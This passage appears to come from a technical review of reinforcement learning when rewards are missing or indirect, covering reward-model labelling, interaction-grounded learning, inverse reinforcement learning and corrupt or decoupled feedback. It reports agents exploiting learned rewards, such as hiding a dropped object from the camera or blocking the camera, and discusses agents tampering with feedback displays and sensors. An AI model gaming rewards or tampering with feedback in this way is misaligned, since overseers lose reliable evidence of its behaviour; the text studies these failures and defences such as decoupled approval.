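S3G beat an agent that had the true reward in two tasks. Finn and colleagues think this is because the inferred reward gave better guidance along the way. In the obstacle task, the agent that saw every reward succeeded only 36% of the time, so it must have had trouble learning from the reward. The obstacle result therefore partly reflects the training method, not only the missing rewards.

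S3G is also biased toward behaviour that worked before. If a robot trained on ferns starts watering cacti in an unlabelled room, step 3 will tend to lower the predicted reward for doing so. That correction is right only if the cacti don't need water.

### Labelling a recorded dataset

A robot may have to learn entirely from recorded data, which is called offline reinforcement learning. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) train a reward model on a few annotated episodes, use it to label all the recorded episodes, and then train a policy on the labelled data. Their experiments used a simulated robot arm on four tasks, such as stacking a banana, with about 8,000 recorded episodes per task. The true reward was 0 until the arm completed the task and 1 from then on.

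In one version, the reward model received the correct reward for every step of 16 to 47 successful episodes per task. A policy trained with this model was sometimes no better than one that copied the successful episodes. The researchers then added the unlabelled episodes to the reward model's training data, with every step labelled 0. The policy then performed close to the level it reached with true rewards. Without the zero labels, policies seldom performed as well, even with eight times as many annotations.

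The zero rewards were wrong for unlabelled episodes that had succeeded. But the labelled episodes were all successes, so a model trained only on them had little information about what failure looks like.

A second version needs only a list of successful episodes, 181 to 371 per task, with no record of when each one succeeded. It starts with a crude guess, labelling each successful episode 0 up to a fixed time and 1 afterwards, and all unlabelled episodes 0. It then splits the data in half, trains a reward model on each half, and uses each model to relabel the other half. After several rounds, this worked about as well as the version with step-by-step annotations. An agent trained to copy the same successful episodes scored only one-third to two-thirds as high as one trained with true rewards.

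These counts understate the annotation required. To choose between reward models, Konyushkova and colleagues annotated another 59 to 101 episodes per task, more than the first version used for training. The annotations also came from the simulator, so they contained no human mistakes.

The choice of offline algorithm also mattered. Critic-regularised regression, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that seem better, performed well with an imperfect reward model. D4PG had learned something in all four tasks from true rewards, but it failed completely with the same kind of learned reward. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that copying limits the damage from errors in the reward.

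### Treating unlabelled data as a mixture

Labelling every unlabelled episode as a failure becomes less accurate as the agent improves. Xu and Denil, in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, study this in a popular form of imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and gives the agent more reward for behaviour that looks more like the expert's. Once the agent starts to succeed, the classifier can separate the two only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting, and its rewards stop being useful.

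Their remedy is to treat the agent's experience as a mixture in which a share η (eta) are successes. The classifier can then estimate its mistakes on failures without any labelled failures:

share of failures it accepts = (share of unlabelled data it accepts − η × share of known successes it accepts) / (1 − η)

Suppose 40% of the unlabelled data are successes (η = 0.4), and the classifier accepts 90% of the known successes and 42% of the unlabelled data. The successes it accepts should make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the unlabelled data. The other 6% it accepts must be failures, and since failures make up 60% of the data, the classifier wrongly accepts 10% of them. A method that treated all unlabelled data as failures would have counted all 42% as mistakes.

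Training reduces both this estimate and the share of successes that the classifier misses, replacing these counts with a smooth measure of error. A large network can reduce both by memorising the known successes. If it accepts all of them but only 30% of the unlabelled data, the estimate is negative, although the true value cannot be. The algorithm therefore reverses its training step when the estimate falls too far below zero.

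The method needs a value for η, and a wrong one harms the classifier. If the designers in this example assumed 0.2, the estimated share of wrongly accepted failures would be 30% instead of 10%, and the classifier would learn to reject real successes. In a banana-lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values led the classifier to treat everything as a failure, and higher values as a success. The right value should rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed, and performance on their two robot-arm tasks eventually levelled off or declined.

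They also use the method to decide when to trust a reward model. The known "successes" are states with observed rewards, where the model is reliable, and the agent's own experience is a mixture of reliable and unreliable states. They set the predicted reward to 0 in any state the classifier judges unreliable. When rewards can't be negative, this is as cautious as giving unseen rewards their lowest possible value.

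Without this check, agents exploited the reward model. One dropped the banana but kept receiving a high predicted reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. Another learned to block the camera so that no objects were visible. With the check, agents did about as well in the lifting task as agents trained on true rewards. In a walking task, using the lowest prediction from an ensemble of models helped at first, but the policy then got worse because it reached states where none of the models was reliable.

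### Labelling everything zero

An even simpler method trains no reward model. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, and run an ordinary offline algorithm. This often worked well, although the same approach online made the watering robot incur the monitoring penalty forever.

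Treating missing rewards as zero multiplies the average reward for each state and action by the fraction of its visits that have labels. If that fraction is 10% everywhere, every average reward shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the best policy stays the same. If the fraction varies, some rewards shrink more than others, which can change the best policy.

Unlabelled episodes can improve the robot's behaviour even when they make its value estimates less accurate. Suppose the robot has ten labelled pours on a dry fern, each worth 1, but no labelled episode shows how to reach the fern from the kitchen. The unlabelled episodes show a three-step route and include ten more pours on the fern, which the robot records as 0, so the fern's average reward falls to 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the fern seems to be worth 0.9³ × 0.5, or 0.36, from the kitchen, although its true value is 0.73. That estimate is still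 higher than the value of staying put, so the robot goes to the fern and earns the full 0.73.

Now suppose the labelled episodes already include routes to the fern and to an equally close orchid, where ten labelled pours earned 0.6 each. The same ten zeros lower the fern's average to 0.5, so the robot chooses the orchid and loses 0.4 on every pour. Here the unlabelled data adds bias but no useful coverage. If the orchid also had ten unlabelled pours, its average would fall to 0.3 and the robot would correctly choose the fern.

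Yu and colleagues derive a bound with the same trade-off. The term for bias from wrong rewards grows in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), while the term for errors from too little data grows with the square of the horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100, so extra data helps more in long tasks, even with wrong reward labels.

The experiment used a simulated hopping robot, with 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. The recordings came from expert, medium and random policies. In the table, an expert scores 100. Of the unlabelled steps, the "selected zeros" method uses only those that look valuable under a cautious estimate.

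| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | Zeros | Selected zeros | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
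| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Labelling the unlabelled data with zeros lowered the score in two rows, for different reasons. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, true rewards would have raised the score to 38.9, so the wrong labels caused the drop. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, the score fell from 77.1 to 64.8 and was just as low with true rewards, so the added data caused the drop. Yu and colleagues report this second drop but count the case as one where zeros help.

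Filling in zeros for the missing rewards can also work better than using a reward model. In a maze task, an agent scored 17.2 with labelled data only, 82.7 with zeros and 0.0 with a reward model trained on the labelled steps. Yu and colleagues note that zeros never overstate a reward, whereas a reward model sometimes does, and the agent learns to exploit those errors. This fits with Konyushkova and colleagues' poor results for models trained only on successes. But training only on successes doesn't explain everything, because two methods that also used the unlabelled data as examples of failure scored 0.0 in the maze too. Zeros don't always help either. In Konyushkova and colleagues' robot arm experiments, giving every step of a successful episode a reward of 1 and all other steps 0, without a reward model, did worse than copying in two of the four tasks. Research on filling in estimated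 rewards has continued, for example in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Filling in missing rewards with zeros may work partly because the recorded behaviour is already good. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents on recordings in which every reward was zero, random or the negative of the true reward, and on the hopping task they still learned good policies. Offline algorithms usually assume low returns for anything the data don't cover, so the agent stays close to the recorded behaviour, which in this task is mostly a robot staying upright. The scores of around 100 with expert unlabelled data may therefore owe more to the recorded behaviour than to the few correct rewards. Training an agent on the same data with every reward set to zero would help test this.

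### Collecting human comparisons during training

Staying close to its data protects an offline agent, but an agent that acts for itself will reach states outside the labelled ones, so it needs new labels as it learns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues collected such labels for an agent that never observed a reward. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair.

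Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and trains on the rewards predicted by a reward model. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, favouring pairs that an ensemble of reward models disagrees on, and sends them to a person to compare. The reward models train on all the comparisons collected so far.

The models use the formula for human choices described earlier, so if two clips have predicted total rewards of 3 and 2, people should choose the first 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this to 71%. Without that allowance, a single careless answer about two clips with very different totals could distort the model.

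People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where agents trained with 5,500 comparisons learned substantially in most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The method also worked where no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

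The timing of the comparisons mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. Clips from a beginner's games show many missed balls and few winning shots, so a reward model trained on them can learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good. As the agent improves, it reaches situations those clips never showed, such as the endless rally. Later comparisons would include that rally, and a person could then prefer a clip in which the agent scores.

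Choosing clips by ensemble disagreement was less clearly useful. In some tasks it did worse than choosing at random, possibly because the models in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model can score recordings of a robot, so every episode can have an observed reward, though that reward may be wrong. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues reported tests of 22 such models on 2,831 robot episodes with scores that people had checked. No model did well across all the tasks. Their two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. In the real-robot training described earlier, rewards from their 8-billion-parameter model also led to more successes than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

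The type of score also matters. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict either whether the agent had succeeded or how far it had progressed. Agents trained on the predicted progress scores learned nearly as well as those trained on true rewards, while agents trained on predicted success did much worse. Five levels of progress worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to annotate consistently.

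Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Konyushkova and colleagues had found a looser relationship, in which very accurate reward models reliably produced good policies but some inaccurate ones did too, and it was hard to predict which would do best. The difference may arise because Konyushkova and colleagues used an offline algorithm, which stays close to recorded actions. Lee and colleagues' simulated agents collected new experience as they learned, so they had more chances to find and exploit a labeller's mistakes.

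## Inferring a reward that is never shown from other signals

Scores from a vision-language model are one easily obtained substitute for the true reward, but there are many others. The watering robot could use its owner's tone of voice or how the leaves look the next morning. Such signals may be plentiful even when true labels are scarce. In *Patterns for Learning with Side Information*, Jonschkowski, Höfer and Brock (2015) use the term "side information" for data that are neither inputs nor outputs of the function an algorithm is learning, but that still help it to learn. The owner's tone of voice is side information because it is neither an input nor an output of the reward function.

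A few true labels can show how a cheap signal relates to the reward. Suppose the owner tests the soil after 20 of the robot's 1,000 pours, and a camera scores the leaves after all 1,000. If the 20 tested plants happen to have better leaves than the rest, the robot can lower its estimate of the average reward to compensate. When the leaf score has a correlation ρ with the true reward, whose variance is σ², the variance of the corrected estimate is about

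σ²[(1 − ρ²)/20 + ρ²/1000]

With ρ = 0.9, the variance is 0.0103σ², compared with 0.05σ² for the 20 labels alone. The leaf scores therefore reduce the variance as much as about 77 extra soil tests would, provided the scores relate to the reward in the same way on tested and untested pours.

Without true labels, the robot has nothing to calibrate the signal against, so it has to learn what the signal means by acting and observing the response.

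### Interaction-grounded learning

Xie, Langford and colleagues study this harder case in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021). One example is a smart speaker that learns how its particular user shows pleasure or annoyance. In each round, the agent sees a context x and chooses one of K actions. The environment then generates a true reward r, which is 0 or 1, and a feedback vector y. The agent sees y but never r. The vector might contain the pixels of a gesture or a recording of brain activity. The agent's action doesn't affect the next context, so this is a contextual bandit problem.

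The feedback must contain some information about the reward, and the agent needs a way to separate that information from everything else. Xie and colleagues assume *conditional independence*, which means that once the reward is known, the context and the action provide no further information about the feedback. For example, an owner's smiles at successes may vary, but the variation must not depend on whether the plant is a fern or an orchid, or on whether the agent poured water or left the plant alone.

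The agent learns a *reward decoder* ψ(y), which turns the feedback into a guess between 0 and 1. Unlike a reward model, it uses only what happened after the action. Let V(π) be the true average reward of a policy π, and let p₁ and p₀ be the decoder's average outputs after successes and failures. Because of conditional independence, p₁ and p₀ are the same for every policy, so the policy's average decoded reward is

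V(π)p₁ + (1 − V(π))p₀

If the agent simply maximised this, it could choose a decoder that always outputs 1. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the average decoded reward of a policy that the designers know to be bad, such as choosing at random. The difference simplifies to

[V(π) − V(bad)] × (p₁ − p₀)

The decoder that always outputs 1 now scores zero. To score highly, the agent needs a policy that differs from the bad one and a decoder that can tell successes from failures, so it learns the two together by maximising this expression. Even with an imperfect decoder, the expression ranks policies in the right order as long as p₁ is larger than p₀.

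### Two groups of outcomes, but which is good?

Both factors can also be negative, which makes their product positive. The worst policy with a reversed decoder may then score as well as the best policy with the correct decoder.

Suppose half of the pots are dry, and the robot can pour or skip. It earns 1 for pouring on dry soil or skipping wet soil, and 0 otherwise. The owner responds by tapping the table or clicking their fingers, and has never explained which is which:

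| Soil | Robot pours | Robot skips |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Tap | Click |
| Wet | Click | Tap |

The robot soon finds that the outcomes fall into two groups. If a tap means success, it should water the dry pots, and if a click means success, it should water the wet ones. Random play produces taps half the time, so if taps mean success, a policy that always gets taps beats random play by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A policy that always gets clicks has the same advantage if clicks mean success. The robot therefore can't tell which reward function is right, and more rounds would only give the same results.

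With a third action, pruning, which is always wrong and always gets a click, random play produces taps a third of the time. Always getting taps scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, while always getting clicks scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, so the robot correctly decides that taps are good. This works only because its designers assumed that random play usually fails. If two of the three actions were right for every pot, the same calculation would pick the response that means failure, and the robot would do the wrong thing every time.

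Xie and colleagues state the assumption as

[V(best) − V(bad)] × (p₁ − p₀) ≥ V(bad) + η

for some positive margin η, where p₁ and p₀ come from the best available decoder. If the best policy and decoder are perfect, the bad policy must be right less than half the time. Random play never meets this condition with two actions, but another policy might. If 80% of the pots are wet, always pouring is right only 20% of the time. Measured against that policy, taps score 0.8 and clicks 0.2. A single true label would also settle the question, since the owner only has to say once what a tap means.

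### Learning from handwritten feedback

The online algorithm of Xie and colleagues, E2G, starts with a period of random actions and then alternates single random actions with longer and longer runs of the best policy it has found. With ten actions, one of them correct, η can be as high as 0.8, and the initial period lasts about 310 rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. After that, regret grows as T^(2/3), the same rate as when an agent is penalized for each reward it observes, although here it loses reward by acting at random. The regret bound is also inversely proportional to p₁ − p₀, so it doubles if feedback separates success from failure half as well.

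In one experiment, the context was an image of a handwritten digit and the action was to name it. The feedback was another image, showing a handwritten 1 if the answer was right and a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 rounds of random guesses, the agent's policy named 82.2% of digits correctly. A bandit algorithm that saw the true rewards reached 85.6%, and a classifier trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%. All three used simple linear models.

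Sorting the feedback images into ones and zeros would have been enough to solve that task, but sorting isn't enough in general. Xie and colleagues describe ten versions of the task. In version 3, for example, a right answer produces an image of a 3, and a wrong one produces any other digit with equal probability. Random guessing is right a tenth of the time, so every digit appears in a tenth of the feedback in all ten versions. The feedback alone therefore doesn't identify the version. An agent can identify it by also using the contexts and actions, because the digit for a right answer is the only one that a policy can make appear every time.

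Noise makes p₁ and p₀ harder to separate. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, train a decoder to minimise

I(y; x, a | r̂) − β × I(x, a; r̂)

where r̂ is the decoded reward, β is a constant and I is mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent. The first term pushes the decoder towards conditional independence. The second rewards it for producing an r̂ that depends on what the agent did, which rules out trivial decoders and limits overfitting to noise. In their tests with noisy feedback, this method did better than the original one.

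### When the feedback also depends on the action

Conditional independence often fails. Suppose a computer guesses which number a person is thinking of, shows its guess on a screen and records the person's brain activity. The recording reflects both whether the guess was right and which number the person has just seen.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly the original method can then do. In a version of the paper's example, there are ten equally common contexts, numbered 1 to 10, and the right action in each has the same number as the context. The feedback is the action's number plus the reward, with 10 followed by 1. The best policy scores 0 because it produces all ten feedback values equally often, just as random play does. Always choosing action 1 is right only 10% of the time, but it scores 0.8 because it produces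 feedback of 1 in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random play.

Their remedy is to learn a separate decoder for each action. For a given action, the agent learns one function f that predicts the reward from the context and another, ψ, that decodes it from the feedback, and it makes the covariance between them as large as possible. Once we fix the action and the reward, the context and the feedback are independent, so the two functions can be correlated only through the reward. If the action succeeds with probability q, the covariance is

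q(1 − q)(f₁ − f₀)(ψ₁ − ψ₀)

where the subscripts again mark averages after successes and failures. Reversing both functions leaves the product unchanged, and this can happen for each action separately. With ten actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of right and reversed decoders that fit equally well. The designers must therefore know, for every action, a policy whose success rate with that action is clearly below one half or clearly above it, and which of the two it is.

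Given that knowledge, the learned policy's shortfall after n rounds is at most of the order of √(K³/n), where K is the number of actions, ignoring factors that depend on the complexity of the functions and how well they can separate successes from failures. If the number of actions doubles, keeping the same bound requires about eight times as much data.

Xie, Saran and colleagues tested the method on 271 classification datasets where the feedback consisted of the action and the reward. Its average accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 15.7% for the original method and 58.0% for a bandit algorithm with true rewards. The original method did worse than always giving the same answer, which would have scored 25.3%. On the 83 largest datasets, the new method reached 50.1%, which suggests that it often had too little data. In a simulation of the number-guessing task based on real brain scans, with three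 possible numbers, the new method guessed correctly 89.1% of the time with 1% noise and 64.3% with 10% noise. The original method stayed at about a third, the rate expected by chance.

### When people respond in different ways

Feedback can also depend on who gives it, as when one reader clicks on articles they enjoy and another clicks on articles that annoy them. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, assume that each user expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever the system recommends, but that different users may express it differently. In their model, feedback may depend on the context and the reward, and the action affects it only through the reward.

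Their method uses the context and the feedback to estimate which action the agent took. Suppose the robot chooses at random among five actions, only one of which is right. If the owner's response means "right", it reveals the action. If it means "wrong", four actions remain possible, each with a probability of 25%. The method infers a success whenever the feedback more than doubles the probability of the action taken, which here means raising it above 40%. Nobody has to specify what the response looks like, so the method works for an owner who taps and for one who clicks.

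This again requires success to be rare. With two actions, "right" and "wrong" would both reveal the action, and the robot would have the same problem as in the table of taps and clicks. Dislikes can also be as rare as likes. In data from a real recommendation system, Maghakian and colleagues found that their method sometimes maximised obviously negative feedback. They added a third reward value, −1, for dissatisfied users, but this requires designers to supply a rule for identifying at least some definitely negative feedback.

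In a simulation, 100 users responded with 100 different words. Half of the words meant "good" and half meant "bad", but half of the users used them with the opposite meanings. The method correctly split the users into two groups and the words into two groups.

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first performance guarantee for this setting, with regret of order T^(2/3). It replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual slope, because with a sharp threshold, a small change in the predicted probability, from 39% to 41% in the example above, would change the inferred reward from 0 to 1. When the probabilities are exact, the inferred reward never exceeds the true reward and equals it for the best action, so the best policy for the inferred reward is also the best for the true reward.

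In another digit-naming test, a right answer produced an image of the next digit and a wrong one an image of the previous digit, so a 5 could mean "right" or "wrong" depending on the context. The better of the two algorithms reached 90.3% accuracy with the slope and 89.4% with the sharp threshold. That difference is smaller than the variation between the four runs, so the experiment supports the slope's advantage less clearly than the proof does.

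All these methods treat each action as a separate problem. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the personalised version to tasks with several steps, where the true reward and the feedback come only at the end. The agent first learns how to reach each possible final state, then acts at random there to learn what the feedback means. This extra exploration raises the regret bound from order T^(2/3) to order T^(3/4). For T = 16,000, ignoring constants, that is an increase from 635 to about 1,420.

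The robot can't infer the value of some final states. If it has locked itself in a cupboard, every action leads to the same outcome, so the feedback carries no information about which action it took. The robot then can't tell whether the cupboard is worth 0 or 1, or whether to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the designers to supply the value of such states. For a chatbot that gets stuck giving useless replies, 0 would be a natural choice.

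In a small simulated task where 30% of contexts reversed the feedback, the agent's average reward approached 0.7, close to the best possible 0.729. In a test built from about 3,700 restaurant and film bookings, where the agent asked a question and then made a booking, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

### Inferring rewards from what people do

People also reveal rewards when they act for themselves. If the owner waters the fern every morning and never touches the cactus, the robot can infer something about how the owner wants each plant treated. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain such behaviour.

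To do this, it needs a model of how people choose. In a common one, the probability that a person takes action a in state s is proportional to

e^(βQ(s, a))

where Q is the action's value to that person and β measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose the owner has time for one plant a day and picks the fern over the orchid 73% of the time. With β = 1, watering the fern must be worth 1 more than watering the orchid. With β = 2, the same choices imply a difference of 0.5. If the owner has mixed up the two plants' names and usually waters the wrong one, β is in effect −1, and the orchid is worth 1 more. The robot would see the same behaviour in all three cases.

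*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several proofs of how serious this is. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is generally not enough to infer both a person's reward function and how they choose actions. Skalse and Abate showed that the formula above leads to the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. When actions vary continuously, as in steering a robot arm, even a tiny error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward.

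### Learning the link from examples

Schwarzer and colleagues learn from examples how to infer rewards from behaviour, so they do not have to choose a model of behaviour. They collect many tasks whose rewards are known. For each task, the training data contain some behaviour that indicates the goal and a separate set of states with their true rewards. One neural network summarises the behaviour as a list of numbers. A second uses this summary to predict the reward of a given state, and training minimises the squared error of its predictions. For a new task, the agent sees only the behaviour, predicts the rewards from it and trains a policy on them.

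Suppose an owner always points one pot to the left of the one they mean. An agent that assumes people point at their goals would water the wrong plant, but a network trained on enough examples would learn the shift. If the owner pointed at random, the network could not learn from the pointing which plant they meant.

The mean reward given the behaviour is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error, so with enough data the agent acts on this mean reward. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the agent's expected return approaches the best possible given that behaviour as the number of training tasks grows. The proof assumes that the network can represent the mean reward, training finds the best fit, the labelled states cover the whole state space, and the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples.

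One test task required a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and place it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. Schwarzer and colleagues scored each policy by the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that it closed. Their method scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on true rewards. Three methods that imitate demonstrations scored 0 or less.

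These results took a lot of data, with 10,000 labelled states for each of 1,280 training tasks. The next table shows scores with less data, using demonstrations that circled the wrong place.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach a goal | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
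| True rewards | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The variety of tasks mattered more than the total number of labels. The third row has better scores than the second, even though it uses 128,000 labels in total and the second uses 800,000. This makes sense if the hard part is learning how behaviour relates to goals, since each task provides only one goal to learn from.

The method also did at least as well as an earlier one by Shah and colleagues on the earlier method's benchmark of small grids. The earlier method learns a model of how the person plans, then searches for a reward that would explain their behaviour.

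Most of the new method's failures came from gaps in the labelled states. The policy reached states unlike any in the training data, where the predicted rewards were wrong, and exploited the errors. Offline algorithms limit this overgeneralisation by staying close to the recorded behaviour, but this doesn't help when the recorded behaviour circles around the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest labelling more of the states that the policy visits. All their demonstrations came from scripts, whereas real people may gesture differently from one another or change their gestures as they get used to a robot. The guarantee would then no longer apply.

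### What takes the place of the observed reward

Each method replaces the observed reward with knowledge from its designers:

| Method | What the agent learns from | What the designers must know or supply |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated cheap signal | Many signals and a few true rewards | That the signal has the same meaning with and without labels |
| Interaction-grounded learning | Feedback on its actions | That feedback depends only on the reward, and a policy that does badly |
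| Action-inclusive version | Feedback on its actions | That feedback depends only on the reward and the action, and a clearly bad or good policy for each action |
| Personalised version | Feedback on its actions | That feedback depends only on the reward and the context, and that success is rare in every context |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A person's own actions | How that person chooses |
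| Supervised Reward Inference | A person's behaviour | Many examples of similar behaviour with known rewards |

The agent can't fully check this knowledge against its own experience, because a reversed decoder fits the feedback as well as the right one. A few true reward labels can tell the two apart. If the right decoder is correct 90% of the time and its errors are independent, comparing it with five true rewards and taking the majority will distinguish it from its reverse 99% of the time. The action-inclusive version would need five labels for each action, so 50 for ten actions. In the personalised version, each user's responses could be reversed separately, so 100 users could require 500 labels.

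Such a small check would catch a reversed decoder but could easily miss an error that occurs only in certain situations. For example, if the owner smiles whenever the robot waters a favourite orchid, even when the soil is already soaked, the robot will overwater the orchid unless some of the labels come from that pot.

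## When the agent's behaviour affects the evidence about reward

The agent's actions partly determine which situations its evidence about the reward comes from. An agent may stay where its sensor is faulty, interfere with the sensor, or learn from whichever person sets the easiest goal. It can do these things without intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high observed rewards.

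### States that only the agent inside them can judge

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. The house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower gets evidence about the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, so nothing it learns in the kitchen can contradict the false reading.

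With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. In state s, it receives a pair

(s′, R̂ₛ(s′))

where s′ is a randomly chosen state and R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward of s′ as observed from s. If the agent can't observe that reward from s, it receives ⊥. Whether the observation is corrupt depends on where the agent is, not on the state it is learning about. In the shower, the robot may get false readings about any room, but in the kitchen it can get a correct one about the shower.

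An *observation graph* has an arrow from state s to state s′ if the agent can observe the reward of s′ while in s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only arrow points back to itself. With decoupled feedback, several states can have arrows to the same state.

The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reward of state 1, then the reward of state 2.

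| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, ⊥) | (⊥, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because that would make both readings false. With decoupled feedback, it can rule out every answer except (0, 1), because any other would mean that both states were corrupt.

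### How many viewpoints the agent needs

Suppose that some states are known to be safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can get from any state to any other and, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q states.

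In the first case, the agent can trust the observation from the safe state. In the second, it has at least 2q + 1 observations of the same reward. At most q are false, so at least q + 1 are correct and agree with each other, which makes the majority right. If q = 2, five observations include at least three correct ones. With only four, two false observations could agree and tie with the two correct ones.

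The agent can collect the observations by moving at random until it has observed each state from every state where it can be observed. On average, this takes at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the expected length of the quickest route between the two states that are hardest to travel between. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps, so the theorem shows what is possible but doesn't provide a practical method. Under the same conditions, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that did badly in the corrupt reward MDP approaches zero.

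The guarantee requires more than 2q viewpoints of each state, where q is the number of risky states that may be corrupt. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides only one, so the guarantee does not hold if even one risky state may be corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues apply the conditions to three richer sources of evidence. A person's actions mostly reveal which nearby states they prefer, so a robot that watches people may have too few viewpoints on a distant room. Stories can describe any state, and a robot can hear them almost anywhere, so it could realistically have more than 2q viewpoints. A supervisor can evaluate any situation, including the shower, while the robot is in a safe laboratory.

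The majority vote protects against faulty sensors, but not against errors in the source. If a novel describes a cactus that thrives on daily watering, the robot will hear the same mistake in every room. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that biased stories and irrational supervisors probably need different assumptions. They expect agents that combine several kinds of evidence to be the safest.

They also show how watching people can mislead an agent. In a version with two rooms, the robot can go to the kitchen or the study by itself, or it can let its owner steer. When it lets the owner steer in the study, it always sees a push towards staying there, yet it ends up in the kitchen half the time. There are two explanations:

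- The owner wants it in the study, but the push works only half the time.
- The owner wants it in the kitchen and pushes it that way, which works half the time, but the robot's camera misreads the push.

The robot would see the same things in both cases. It can't get better evidence in the kitchen, because the owner's pushes have no effect there. If it considers a misreading unlikely, it will stay in the study forever. If the second explanation is true, no policy has a higher regret. Everitt and colleagues note that this example is much more contrived than the shower one, so agents that learn from human actions may be less vulnerable.

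### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Sometimes the agent's action corrupts the feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that can tamper with every feedback channel. These agents learn from *approval*, a supervisor's score that already accounts for an action's long-term consequences. The agent can therefore be myopic, choosing the action with the highest approval and ignoring all later feedback.

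In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer. The theory assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the agent asks about:

observed approval = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

Here δ(s, k) is the true approval for action k in state s, and c(s′) is an error that depends on s′, the state the agent's actual action led to.

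Suppose the watering robot can water a fern, which has a true approval of 1, or knock the feedback display, which has a true approval of 0. Knocking the display adds 10 to the next number it shows. The robot currently takes each action half the time.

| Robot asks about | Average observed approval for watering | Average observed approval for knocking |
|---|---|---|
| The action it takes | 1 | 10 |
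| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the first row, knocking the display looks better by 9. In the second row, the robot happens to knock the display half of the times it asks about each action. Both averages therefore rise by 5, and watering is still better by 1.

The same cancellation works for policy gradients, a common method that adjusts a policy's parameters θ to make well-scored actions more probable. The expected adjustment is proportional to

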